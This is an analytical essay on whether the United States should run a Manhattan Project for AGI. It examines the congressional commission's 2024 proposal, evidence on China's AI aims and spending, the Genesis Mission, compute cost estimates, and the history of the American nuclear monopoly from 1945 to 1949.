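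Some of the journalist's complaints were about competence. The report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and describes OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". One reader, who shared the worry about a race, replied that such errors don't affect whether AGI would matter. That seems right, though they suggest that no specialist checked a draft. The muddled definition is more serious, because Congress would have to spend money based on it.

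The same reader objected that a plan from 2017 is little evidence of what Chinese leaders privately want now, since so many people have changed their minds about AI since then. The journalist answered that if a commission with these resources could not produce evidence of an AGI race, that was a reason to doubt there was one. This inference is fair but weaker than it first appears, because the commission receives classified briefings and puts some of what it learns into a classified annex. The public report might not contain its best evidence.

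Kuiken's reasoning suggests that there was no secret proof of a Chinese AGI programme. He told Axios that he had urged his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than they had thought. Someone who had seen evidence of such a programme would probably not argue this way. Frisch and Peierls had reasoned similarly about Germany.

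This is a better argument than Helberg's because it does not depend on a fact that nobody has established. For the same reason, it is almost impossible to refute. If China shows no sign of racing, one can say the surprise has not come yet. The argument also leaves out the possibility that an American programme might persuade China to start its own. The reader who criticised the journalist thought China had not been racing so far, and that its decision whether to race would depend heavily on what the United States seemed to intend.

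Much more evidence about China's aims has appeared since 2024, some of it from the commission's own staff. Luong explains that Chinese documents often use a term that English speakers translate as either "general AI" or "artificial general intelligence". In those documents, the term means AI with broad abilities and does not imply a comparison with human intelligence. Officials link it to goals such as higher manufacturing productivity. An American who reads in translation that Beijing is promoting AGI could easily mistake an industrial policy for a race to superintelligence.

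Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave the most direct denial. He told the House Select Committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI", and described an effort that runs from chips to applications (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* takes a similar view, but it adds little independent support because it comes from Chan's own institution. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from the Rhodium Group, a separate research firm, reaches much the same conclusion, that China is competing "on a different axis" by getting low-cost, nearly leading models into wide use.

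At the same hearing, Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the committee, "We are in a race". In *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026), he expects victory to go to whoever "fields the best models" on the best infrastructure. The two witnesses disagree less than it seems, because he is describing a contest over the quality and use of AI across industry, government and the military. China could be competing hard in that contest without having AGI as a goal.

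Spending is a way to check for a Chinese crash programme without relying on what officials say. Luong cites estimates that four American companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. Another estimate puts the Chinese figure at up to $98 billion, still less than a third of the American one. Analysts expected the American total to pass $400 billion in 2026 and the Chinese total to stay flat. Among models with published or estimated figures for 2025, the largest American training run used about 33 times as much computing as the largest Chinese one. A crash programme normally brings a steep rise in spending, as the Manhattan Project did after 1942, and these figures show no such rise in China.

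American export controls prevent China from freely buying the best chips, and Luong leaves open whether Beijing prefers cheap, widely used AI or has settled for it because of those controls. If it has settled, its aims could change once it has the hardware. The House Select Committee on the CCP quotes Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of China's semiconductor association, as saying that China imports chips "to catch up better" and will eventually draw level or even take the lead. Xi Jinping told the party leadership in April 2025 that China should build AI hardware and software that it fully controls. Both remarks concern independence and leadership in AI, and neither mentions AGI. But a country that reached those goals would be much better placed to try for AGI if it wanted to.

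Beijing's pursuit of American AI also has limits. In testimony published by the commission, Lohn (2026) called China's incentives to steal American AI "mixed". China is trying to acquire expertise, hardware and models, but it has also banned American models and restricted purchases of American chips, partly out of fear that foreign systems could contain hidden traps. Washington has been inconsistent too. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped refusing by default to license exports to China of the H200, a powerful previous-generation Nvidia chip, and began reviewing applications case by case. The House committee cited reports that more than 400,000 of the chips could reach China's leading AI companies. A government convinced that it was racing China to a decisive weapon would probably not license those sales.

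The best recent evidence for alarm is about Chinese companies' capabilities, which are easier to observe than Chinese leaders' intentions. Mahmood (2026), another witness at the April hearing, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the Select Committee, warned that even a six-month lag could no longer be assumed in areas such as cybersecurity. Its main example was an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and modify, from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer reported in September that this model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which its makers had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That lag is only slightly shorter than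 six months, and the greater change is that anybody can now obtain the capability, and can remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

In their foreword, the two committees' chairmen wrote that America is "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" while Beijing uses "stolen intelligence to close the gap". Federal investigators had found that major Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own systems on them. The foreword describes Beijing's strategy as commercial, with China aiming to give away good models, win users around the world and make them dependent. In this account, only the United States is racing for superintelligence, while China follows closely and copies what it can.

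A close follower can still be dangerous, and it might reach AGI soon after the leader without a national plan to do so. A Chinese company might also pursue AGI on its own. But if much of China's progress comes from copying, its speed depends partly on how fast American companies move and how well they protect their work. A faster American programme with poor security would speed up both countries, much as Fuchs's reports from Los Alamos helped the Soviet Union. The public evidence supports the claim that China wants to lead in AI and can stay within months of the frontier, but not Helberg's claim that China is racing towards AGI. It supports the word "regardless" in the third premise even less.

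### After 2024

All twelve members again voted for the commission's next report, the *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), which appeared in November 2025. Its best-known proposal was a new body to run economic statecraft, such as sanctions and export controls. The body would merge offices now in the Commerce, Treasury, State and Defense departments, according to the USCC's *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* (2025). Kuiken told ChinaTalk that mid-level officials handle these matters today and that decisions "languish" before they reach anyone senior. The proposal aimed to deny China technology more effectively, rather than to build an AGI.

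The commission's emphasis on being first later shifted partly to quantum computing. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), the commission called for a large national effort and wrote that whoever leads in quantum "(and artificial intelligence)" will "control the encryption of the digital economy". Another commissioner, Leland Miller, still spoke of AGI in the ChinaTalk interview, where he described a "nightmare scenario" that included China reaching AGI first, breaking the codes that protect data, or making some other enormous advance in AI.

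In its 2025 report, the commission put a recommendation on advanced technology competition entirely in a classified annex. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, jokingly asked Kuiken to blink twice if it was another Manhattan Project. Kuiken referred him to the annex, so outsiders can't tell whether the recommendation concerned AGI. Kuiken himself brought up the 2024 proposal, with some pride. "We were way ahead of the curve on that conversation," he said. Schneider replied that he had not needed the government, because "a few trillion dollars of global capitalism" had done the job.

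Schneider's joke raises a real problem for the proposal. The commission had asked for public money and long contracts so that companies would build at a racing pace, and the companies then did so with private money. A state programme might still offer better security or public control, but the commission mentioned neither in its recommendation.

By the summer of 2026, Kuiken's priority had shifted to a national data strategy, which he called "our most important recommendation", according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a Chinese news site's hostile account of a Reuters story. The commission had just published a study arguing that American companies had nearly exhausted the open internet as training material, while China was systematically gathering data from factories, vehicles and businesses. In March, Luong had made the related argument that China expects to win through wide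 adoption and constant improvement rather than through "a single breakthrough model". If countries gain an advantage in AI that way, a Manhattan Project would have no single goal to reach.

Kuiken had also led a delegation to China in late July, the commission's first visit in seven years, and complained that it could not get many of the meetings it wanted. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology quoted in the same article, said that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in American policy rather than a neutral investigator. Chinese technology executives therefore have little to gain from speaking frankly to the commissioners, so it is harder for the commissioners to learn what those companies are trying to build.

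The commission's latest report, the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), came out on 18 November 2026 and does not seem to repeat the call for an AGI programme. None of its ten chapter titles mentions AGI, and neither does Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary of the main proposals, although a short summary of 30 recommendations could have omitted a minor one. The AI measures in the summary are defensive. Chinese open-weight models would need independent security tests and time-limited approval before anyone used them in critical infrastructure or with sensitive personal data. Companies selling advanced AI chips to China would have to show that the sales did not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. The commission also proposed an "American data initiative" to coordinate federal data management. The report's chapter on China's AI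 industry, "from Wafer to Weights", is labelled "Part One", so a second part will presumably follow.

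## What a Manhattan Project for AI would consist of

In the two years after the commission's recommendation, officials in Washington applied the name "Manhattan Project" to a science programme, a push for nuclear power and the general speed of the AI industry, none of which is a project to build AGI. The race argument's fifth premise, that a government crash programme is the way to be first, depends on a more clearly defined project.

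### Seven features of the original

The Manhattan Project had one goal, a working bomb, and one commander, General Leslie Groves. It was secret and had priority for scarce materials, and the government owned the plants and the weapons even where companies did the work. Its leaders feared a particular rival, Germany, and by 1942 the physics was advanced enough for engineers to begin work.

Of these features, central command and priority access to materials speed up the work, provided the science is ready. Secrecy instead protects a lead, and state ownership determines who controls the result. Fear of a rival explains why a government starts such a project, but a frightened government may still do very little.

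The commission's proposal had a goal, a rival and a priority rating for materials, but it left open who would command the programme, who would own the AGI and whether the work would be secret. Aschenbrenner's "Project" is much closer to the Manhattan Project, except that the companies would stay in private hands. Both proposals assume that the science is ready, though Aschenbrenner, unlike the commission, argued for this at length.

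### Programmes and slogans

Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, used the comparison twice in one week in February 2025. In Albuquerque, he described "a second Manhattan Project coming, which is the very fast moving pace of AI" (Grover, 2025). He was describing an industry's progress, which required no new project. Three days later he was at Oak Ridge, where the wartime project had enriched its uranium. According to WPLN's local radio report *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*, he told journalists that it was critical for the United States to win this race too. He announced that his department would promote nuclear energy at the site, mainly to power AI.

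The same visit illustrated that private companies were building the technology. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* describes a day-long event in which scientists from nine national laboratories tried out advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic on research problems. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, stood beside Wright at the news conference. In 1943 companies came to Oak Ridge to help with a secret the government held, whereas in 2025 government scientists were there testing the companies' models.

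Nine months later, on 24 November 2025, Trump applied the slogan to a programme. His executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House seems not to have been very committed to the comparison, since its announcement that day, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), credited the Apollo programme as the inspiration.

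The order aims to apply AI to science. It directed the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one platform, train specialised models on the data, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and run experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems to work on, in fields such as fusion, critical materials and biotechnology, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. The order does not mention AGI, and it refers to a race for "global technology dominance" without naming a rival country.

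The order also sets up the work as an ordinary federal programme. The energy secretary runs it inside his department, while the president's science adviser provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. Outside partners, including universities and companies, can join if they pass security checks, and the order left the department to work out who would own any inventions. The work depends on whatever money Congress provides, a condition that appears seven times in the order.

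Congress has provided little money for the Genesis Mission. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, largely as computing time and access to their models. But both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft in November capped funding for Genesis work at about $468 million. Darío Gil, the official in charge, said "We are limited by funding" and calls the mission "a decade-long endeavor", whereas Groves had enough money but little time.

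Genesis has still produced a fair amount of work. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions, 33 scientific challenges and a new supercomputer at Oak Ridge called Lux. One project aims to simulate up to a billion electricity-grid scenarios in a day, and another to speed up the design and licensing of reactors. The grants are normal research funding. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reported a round of $159 million in October. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, the overall goal is to double American scientific productivity within ten years, and Gil has had to deny reports that he is diverting other research funds to reach it. This may be a very good use of AI, but a programme with 33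 challenges and a ten-year horizon is a poor example of a crash programme, and its success or failure would not be evidence about a race to AGI.

The smallest body has the most alarming name, the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump created on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a task force to coordinate federal policy, whose members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and it is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and companies. The name means less than it seems to, because Trump has tried to rebrand all AI as "super intelligence". The Department of Energy has followed him and now calls Lux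 a "Super Intelligence" supercomputer. Anyone who reads these documents using the usual definition of superintelligence will wrongly conclude that Washington is building it.

Policy on military AI also points towards the government buying and protecting AI systems rather than building its own. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says they are to adapt "the best commercial and open-source technologies". Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) adds that agencies are to protect the leading models, and the data centres that run them, from foreign adversaries.

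The table compares these cases with the original. "Not stated" means that the proposal leaves the matter open.

| Case | One goal | State owns result | Central command | Secrecy | Priority for materials | Feared rival | Science ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commission's proposal, 2024 | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Assumed |
| Aschenbrenner's "Project", 2024 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Argued |
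| Wright's "Manhattan Project 2", 2025 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Assumed |
| Genesis Mission order, 2025 | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes, for its own aims |
| Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Does not apply |
| Private laboratories, 2026 | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Probably |

Neither of the two things the government has set up resembles the Manhattan Project, and the two proposals that do have not been carried out. The private laboratories resemble it in some ways. Several openly want to build AGI, keep their methods secret, and fear being beaten by each other as much as by China. But they sell products and buy chips at market prices, and nobody commands them all.

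Aschenbrenner's forecast in *Situational Awareness* of an official AGI project could still come true. So far the government has responded to a frightening year in AI with a task force and a voluntary accord under which the industry more or less polices itself. Company executives signed the accord in the week before the task force was announced.

### Is AGI one engineering project away?

Authority and money don't help if researchers don't yet know what to build. Levin and Maas's 2020 paper is about how to tell when they do. A "runway", in the paper's terms, is the stage when the main theoretical breakthroughs have been made and a huge engineering effort could finish the job within several years. A "sprint" is a state's heavily funded effort to do the remaining work.

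Whether a sprint can work depends on what Levin and Maas call the surface area of the problem, meaning how easily people can divide it up and work on the parts at the same time. A problem with little surface area needs a few very good thinkers to have ideas in the right order, and hiring a thousand more people won't speed them up. The American military research agency DARPA learned this between 1983 and 1993, when it spent about $100 million a year on a programme aimed at something like AGI. Levin and Maas think the agency misjudged how far along the science was.

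They set out three possibilities for AGI. The runway might lie ahead, which they thought most likely in 2020. The field might already be on it, if existing methods needed only more computing power and data. Or there might never be a runway, because a single unexpected discovery would suddenly turn existing technology into AGI, leaving nothing for a Manhattan Project to speed up.

To tell these apart, Levin and Maas proposed six signals, which they admitted were rough. Three of them look fairly clear in late 2026. Progress depends heavily on capital, because developers improve models partly by buying more chips. Researchers can work in parallel, and several companies have reached similar abilities within months of each other by related methods, which would be strange if progress depended on one speculative idea. The behaviour of well-informed people has also changed. In 2020, no AI laboratory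 had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion, and Levin and Maas took this as evidence against a runway. Computing for GPT-3, that year's most startling model, had cost an estimated $12 million. The big American companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI.

That last signal, investors' spending, is weaker evidence of a roadmap than it would have been in 2020, because investors in 2026 can expect to make money from AI that falls well short of AGI. The paper also suggests watching governments, because they may know something the public doesn't. The US government's reluctance to fund Genesis, like its chip sales to China, suggests that it does not think AGI is a few years of engineering away, though it may be wrong.

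The speed of feedback varies. A programmer can check an AI's code in minutes, but a large training run takes months, and some abilities become apparent only in slow work in the real world.

The remaining two signals are weak. The first is a "production function" for AGI, an estimate of how much progress a given amount of money, data and computing power would produce. Developers can forecast quite well how a model's errors in predicting text will fall as they train it with more computing power, but nobody has a comparable formula for reaching AGI. The second is a list of sub-problems that, once solved, would add up to the finished product. Groves had such a list, but an AGI programme would first have to agree on what it was building, which the commission's two-part definition leaves unsettled.

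On balance, it looks much more likely than it did in 2020 that money can buy progress in AI, and I don't expect a government that began now to repeat DARPA's mistake of starting decades too early. It is harder to say whether money could buy enough progress to reach AGI.

### The cost, and what it would buy

In its peak year, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of national output. The Congressional Research Service (2009) estimates that it took 1 per cent of federal spending that year and cost about $22 billion in 2008 dollars over five fiscal years. *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, applies the peak-year share of output to the modern American economy and gets about $122 billion.

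Private companies' spending on AI passed the Manhattan Project's peak-year share of national output some time ago. On Luong's figures, analysts expected the American total for 2026 to exceed $400 billion. That is about 1.3 per cent of national output, more than three times the project's share in its peak year. The gap is even larger in inflation-adjusted dollars, since the entire wartime project cost perhaps $35 billion in today's money, which the companies now spend in about a month.

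Epoch AI also estimated how much computing a national programme could buy, assuming it spent $244 billion a year for three years, or $732 billion in total. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 22 billion operations per second for each dollar of its price, so $732 billion would buy roughly 1.6 × 10²² operations per second. Over a 100-day training run, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁹ operations if every chip ran at full speed, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 1.2 × 10²⁹. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Epoch AI describes the increase as about 10,000 times, though the ratio of its own figures is closer to 6,000.

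This estimate assumes generous funding. The $244 billion is 0.8 per cent of output, the share that went to NASA at the height of Apollo, and the calculation keeps spending at that share for three years. The Manhattan Project's peak share was half that, and would buy half as much computing. Even with the larger budget, Epoch AI expected such a training run to happen only about two years earlier than it would have anyway.

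Two years could matter a great deal in a close race. But the estimate compares a state programme with the private trend as it looked in 2025, and the companies' combined spending has since risen well above $244 billion a year. A government would need much more to outspend them by a wide margin. Levin and Maas defined a Manhattan-scale effort as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which they thought would put it beyond the private sector's reach. Ten times the average spending of the four companies in Luong's figures would now be around $1 trillion a year, so Aschenbrenner's figure of trillions is at least the right order of magnitude. That would be over 3 per cent of national output, about eight times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

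A state programme could get a bigger training run by pooling existing chips as well as by spending more. Those chips are now spread among competing companies, which use many of them to serve customers instead of training new models. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing in 2025. A government with emergency powers could gather far more of it in one place. This is the best argument that a state programme would be faster, but pooling gives only a single jump. After that, the programme can grow only as fast as factories make chips, and in the meantime everybody else who was using the pooled chips has to do without them.

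### Should the state be in charge?

Aschenbrenner cared more about protecting the work from spies and keeping it under the command of elected officials than about speed. Others have reached similar views for different reasons. Ferguson (2025), writing after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, called for a public-private mobilisation on the Manhattan Project's scale and blamed the West's shrinking lead largely on its AI industry's "arrogance, shortsightedness, and greed". He wanted the advanced democracies to keep the lead as a group. This is closer to the wartime project, which included British scientists, than most American versions are.

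The argument from oversight has become stronger as AI models have become more capable. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of the leading AI companies with an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei can each release a model that other people might use to harm millions, but unlike a president, neither has to win an election. The companies' accord with Trump is voluntary, so a company that signed it could presumably withdraw.

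Gibbons's comparison is an equally good argument against a state programme. If the danger is that one person decides, moving the decision from several chief executives to one president makes it worse. A secret programme would also keep the courts, the press and most of Congress from seeing how the president used that power, much as the wartime project shut out Senator Truman. Aschenbrenner's version would give Congress more information but still leave command with the executive branch. *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, objects to the model itself, in which science serves state power and secrecy replaces open inquiry.

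Merging the laboratories would also end the competition between them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, argues that promoting national monopolies has not reliably made nations competitive. Defenders of a state programme could answer that a single commander can keep rival methods alive, as Groves did by backing three ways of making bomb material at once. But Groves knew which three to back. When nobody is sure what the next useful idea will be, companies with different investors are likely to try more ideas than a single programme would. Security rules like those that kept Frisch and Peierls off the MAUD committee would reduce the number of ideas further by excluding foreign researchers, since many of the researchers in American AI laboratories come from abroad.

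Levin and Maas expected that a secret national effort would at least start persistent rumours, because AI researchers know each other and talk. If a few hundred of the best-known researchers disappeared to a guarded site, the Chinese government would notice. They also thought that a government which believed it could sprint to AGI would assume its rival could too, and each would then start early to be safe. An American programme that began as insurance against a Chinese one could lead China to start one, or give it a reason to sabotage the American site.

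Several of the benefits do not require state ownership. Under the June memorandum, agencies already guard models that companies own, and a regulator with legal powers could supervise releases without building anything. This makes the fifth premise harder to defend. A state programme might keep secrets better than the companies do, and it could force them to pool their chips. But it would lose time to the merger, and it might prompt a rival to start competing. Security and lawful control are reasonable grounds for wanting the government involved, but they do not show that a state programme would finish first.

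### An industry that grew out of search and advertising

The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that "political economy" separates AI from the Manhattan Project. In his *Financial Times* column of the same week, he describes the wartime project as a model of expert-run state industrial policy that opened an era of large-scale, publicly funded research. He argues that AI, by contrast, came out of the private sector and the technical and commercial logic of search engines and advertising. Technology companies first paid for it from their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the race towards AGI grew more expensive. Tooze says the result runs on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering".

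This account slightly oversimplifies the history. DARPA was funding work on something like AGI in the 1980s, long before search advertising existed. A government can also take over an industry that began privately, and DuPont was a private company when Groves recruited it.

Tooze is more convincing about what a government takeover would now involve. In 1942 there was no atomic industry to buy, no customers to disappoint and no shareholders to compensate. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Halting the AI boom might, and so might nationalising it, since the companies' value depends on profits that a state programme would take away or delay. Unlike Frisch and Peierls, the people best placed to warn about the danger now also have a financial stake in the answer. Tooze notes that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic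 asked for regulation, critics immediately suspected them of trying to protect their own position.

He also thinks the comparison is popular because it is comforting. People who invoke the Manhattan Project remember that it ended in victory and speak much less of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A government that uses the name is reassured by a story whose ending it already knows, even though it neither owns nor directs the AI industry.

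## Does the first country to build AGI win?

The race argument's second premise is that the first state to have AGI gains a decisive and lasting advantage. The atomic bomb seems to support this, since the United States built it first and was the strongest country in the world when World War II ended. But "first" can refer to several achievements, and a country can manage one without the others.

A country is *first to build* AGI if its system works before anyone else's does, whether or not that gives it an advantage. It is *first to strike* if it attacks before its rival, which it can do even if it wasn't first to build. By the 1960s both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals, and their planners still worried that whoever fired first in a crisis might fare better. A country that builds AGI first holds a *monopoly* until someone else's system works. It has what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic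 advantage* if it can dominate or disarm all its rivals, and that advantage could last indefinitely because the country can also stop them from catching up.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers what China might expect if only the United States had superintelligence. It defines near-total disempowerment as the Communist Party losing power entirely, or China ceasing to be a great power. A richer American economy or a better air force would fall well short of that definition.

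The United States was the first country to build an atomic bomb and is the only one to have used one in war. It held a monopoly for just over four years, from the New Mexico test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. It never had a decisive strategic advantage over the Soviet Union during those years.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Even a short monopoly can matter a great deal during a war. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg on the refugee scientists' fear of a German monopoly, "even a temporary one". Their fear was reasonable, since Hitler would probably have used the bomb at once. The United States dropped its atomic bombs on Japan, which had none and had already lost most of its navy. Japan surrendered within days, though historians disagree about how much this was due to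 the bombs and how much to the Soviet declaration of war, which came between Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

The Soviet Union was a much harder target. The United States had two atomic bombs in 1945, nine in 1946 and 13 in 1947, according to declassified government figures. David Lilienthal, who ran the new Atomic Energy Commission, told President Truman in April 1947 that none of the bombs was ready to use. A team of 39 men needed two days to assemble a single bomb. In 1948 only about 30 American aircraft could carry the bomb, all at one base in New Mexico.

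The stockpile grew to 50 bombs in 1948 and 170 in 1949, but American officers doubted that even this many would win a war. A committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded in May 1949 that if every bomb hit its target, the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee thought the attack alone would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor stop its army from advancing into western Europe.

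The bomb was not much use in diplomacy either. James Byrnes, by then secretary of state, went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about it, and the conference broke up without agreement. Over the next three years Stalin tightened his hold on eastern Europe. In June 1948 he closed the roads, railways and canals into the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The Western powers supplied the city by air for almost a year. Truman also sent about sixty B-29s to Britain, the same type of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, but none of those he sent could carry an atomic bomb.

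Some historians still think the monopoly mattered a good deal, and there is evidence for this in Berlin too. Soviet fighters harassed the transport planes but did not shoot them down. Doing so would have ended the airlift quickly, but it might have started a war. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), argues that American nuclear weapons made Stalin more cautious about war but also less willing to make concessions, because he did not want to look frightened. Marc Trachtenberg gives the monopoly a larger role in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), arguing that it allowed the Western powers to press ahead with a West German state over Soviet objections when their armies in Europe were far too weak to defend one.

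Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South within months of the first Soviet nuclear test, which fits Trachtenberg's view. But the Communists also won the Chinese civil war in 1949, and American troops left Korea the same year, so the test was only one of several reasons for him to feel bolder. At most, the American nuclear monopoly helped keep the Soviet army out of western Europe, which was worth a great deal, but it did not get that army out of Poland.

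To make its monopoly permanent, the United States would have had to stop the Soviet programme by force, or by a threat that Stalin believed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was among those who wanted Washington to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy. Truman's government rejected a preventive war. Officials expected many Americans to find a surprise attack repugnant, and Harmon's findings suggested that it would start a long war.

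The monopoly was also shorter than the people in charge had hoped. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years, partly because he was buying up the world's best uranium ore and believed the Russians had very little. They found enough in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. Fuchs's reports helped them copy the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Holloway estimates that without spies they would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, so spying probably shortened the monopoly by two or three years. The most useful secret was that a bomb would work, and the United States revealed that at Hiroshima. Two weeks later Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme.

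The American lead on the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms, was shorter still. The first American device, tested in November 1952, weighed about 80 tons and needed its own refrigeration plant. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested a less powerful weapon that used some fusion and was small enough for a bomber to carry. In November 1955 it tested a two-stage bomb like the American design, dropping it from an aircraft six months before the United States first did the same. The American lead was either nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet weapon counts as a hydrogen bomb.

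In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The comparison weakens his case, because the United States' nuclear monopoly was not decisive against its main rival, the Soviet Union. For most of the monopoly the United States had too few bombs to defeat the Soviets, and by 1950, when it had about 300, the monopoly had ended.

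### Why AGI might be different

AGI could help its owner design its successor, which an atomic bomb cannot do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how AI might improve AI software, design better chips and help factories make more of them, with each improvement speeding up the next. It cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These are only opinions about something nobody has seen, but if they are right, they support Aschenbrenner's view that a short lead would be worth many years of progress at the old pace.

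The owner of an AGI could also copy it to create more workers, whereas the Manhattan Project could not copy physicists such as Enrico Fermi. Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, described such a workforce to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what Washington would do if a laboratory announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the best 1 per cent of human ones. The number of copies that could run would depend on the number of chips, though, and the United States has far more of these than China.

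Nuclear advantages also level off in a way that AI advantages might not, which is one of the contrasts Klyman and Piliero draw between the two technologies. Once a state can destroy its enemy's cities, a thousand more warheads add very little. A state with better AI might keep finding new uses for each improvement, such as in code-breaking, drug design or running an arms factory.

The most alarming possibility is that AGI could remove a rival's ability to hit back. The first of Mitre's five problems is the sudden appearance of a "decisive wonder weapon". His example is an AI so good at finding flaws in an enemy's cyberdefences that one cyberattack could leave the enemy unable to launch any in return. Mitre presented this as a possibility, and it would stop the enemy's cyberattacks but not its missiles. The disarming strike that Aschenbrenner expected would go further. The Modern War Institute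 article describes how AI might find submarines from their wakes or from tiny changes in water temperature, and track missiles that countries now hide by moving them on trucks and trains.

A lasting advantage could also be economic. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes between temporary gains from being first and leads that reinforce themselves. It suggests that AGI, unlike earlier general-purpose technologies, might allow the second kind. A lead reinforces itself only if being ahead makes the leader grow faster than the follower. If both grow at the same rate, the follower reaches each stage a few months later.

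Officials' views on whether the first country to build AGI wins affect what they want to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government after the arrival of an AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could have carried out only by bypassing its normal procedures.

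### Fearon's countermeasures

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks these fears are exaggerated. His essay "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution" appears in a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). The "revolution" is that a country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945 a small, poor state could not hold out alone against a determined great power. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a minuscule economy, yet its few warheads make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its own.

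If that is so, an AGI that made its owner enormously rich would not enable the owner to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon argues that conquest would require the owner either to destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons before the rival launched any, or to build a nearly perfect defence against them.

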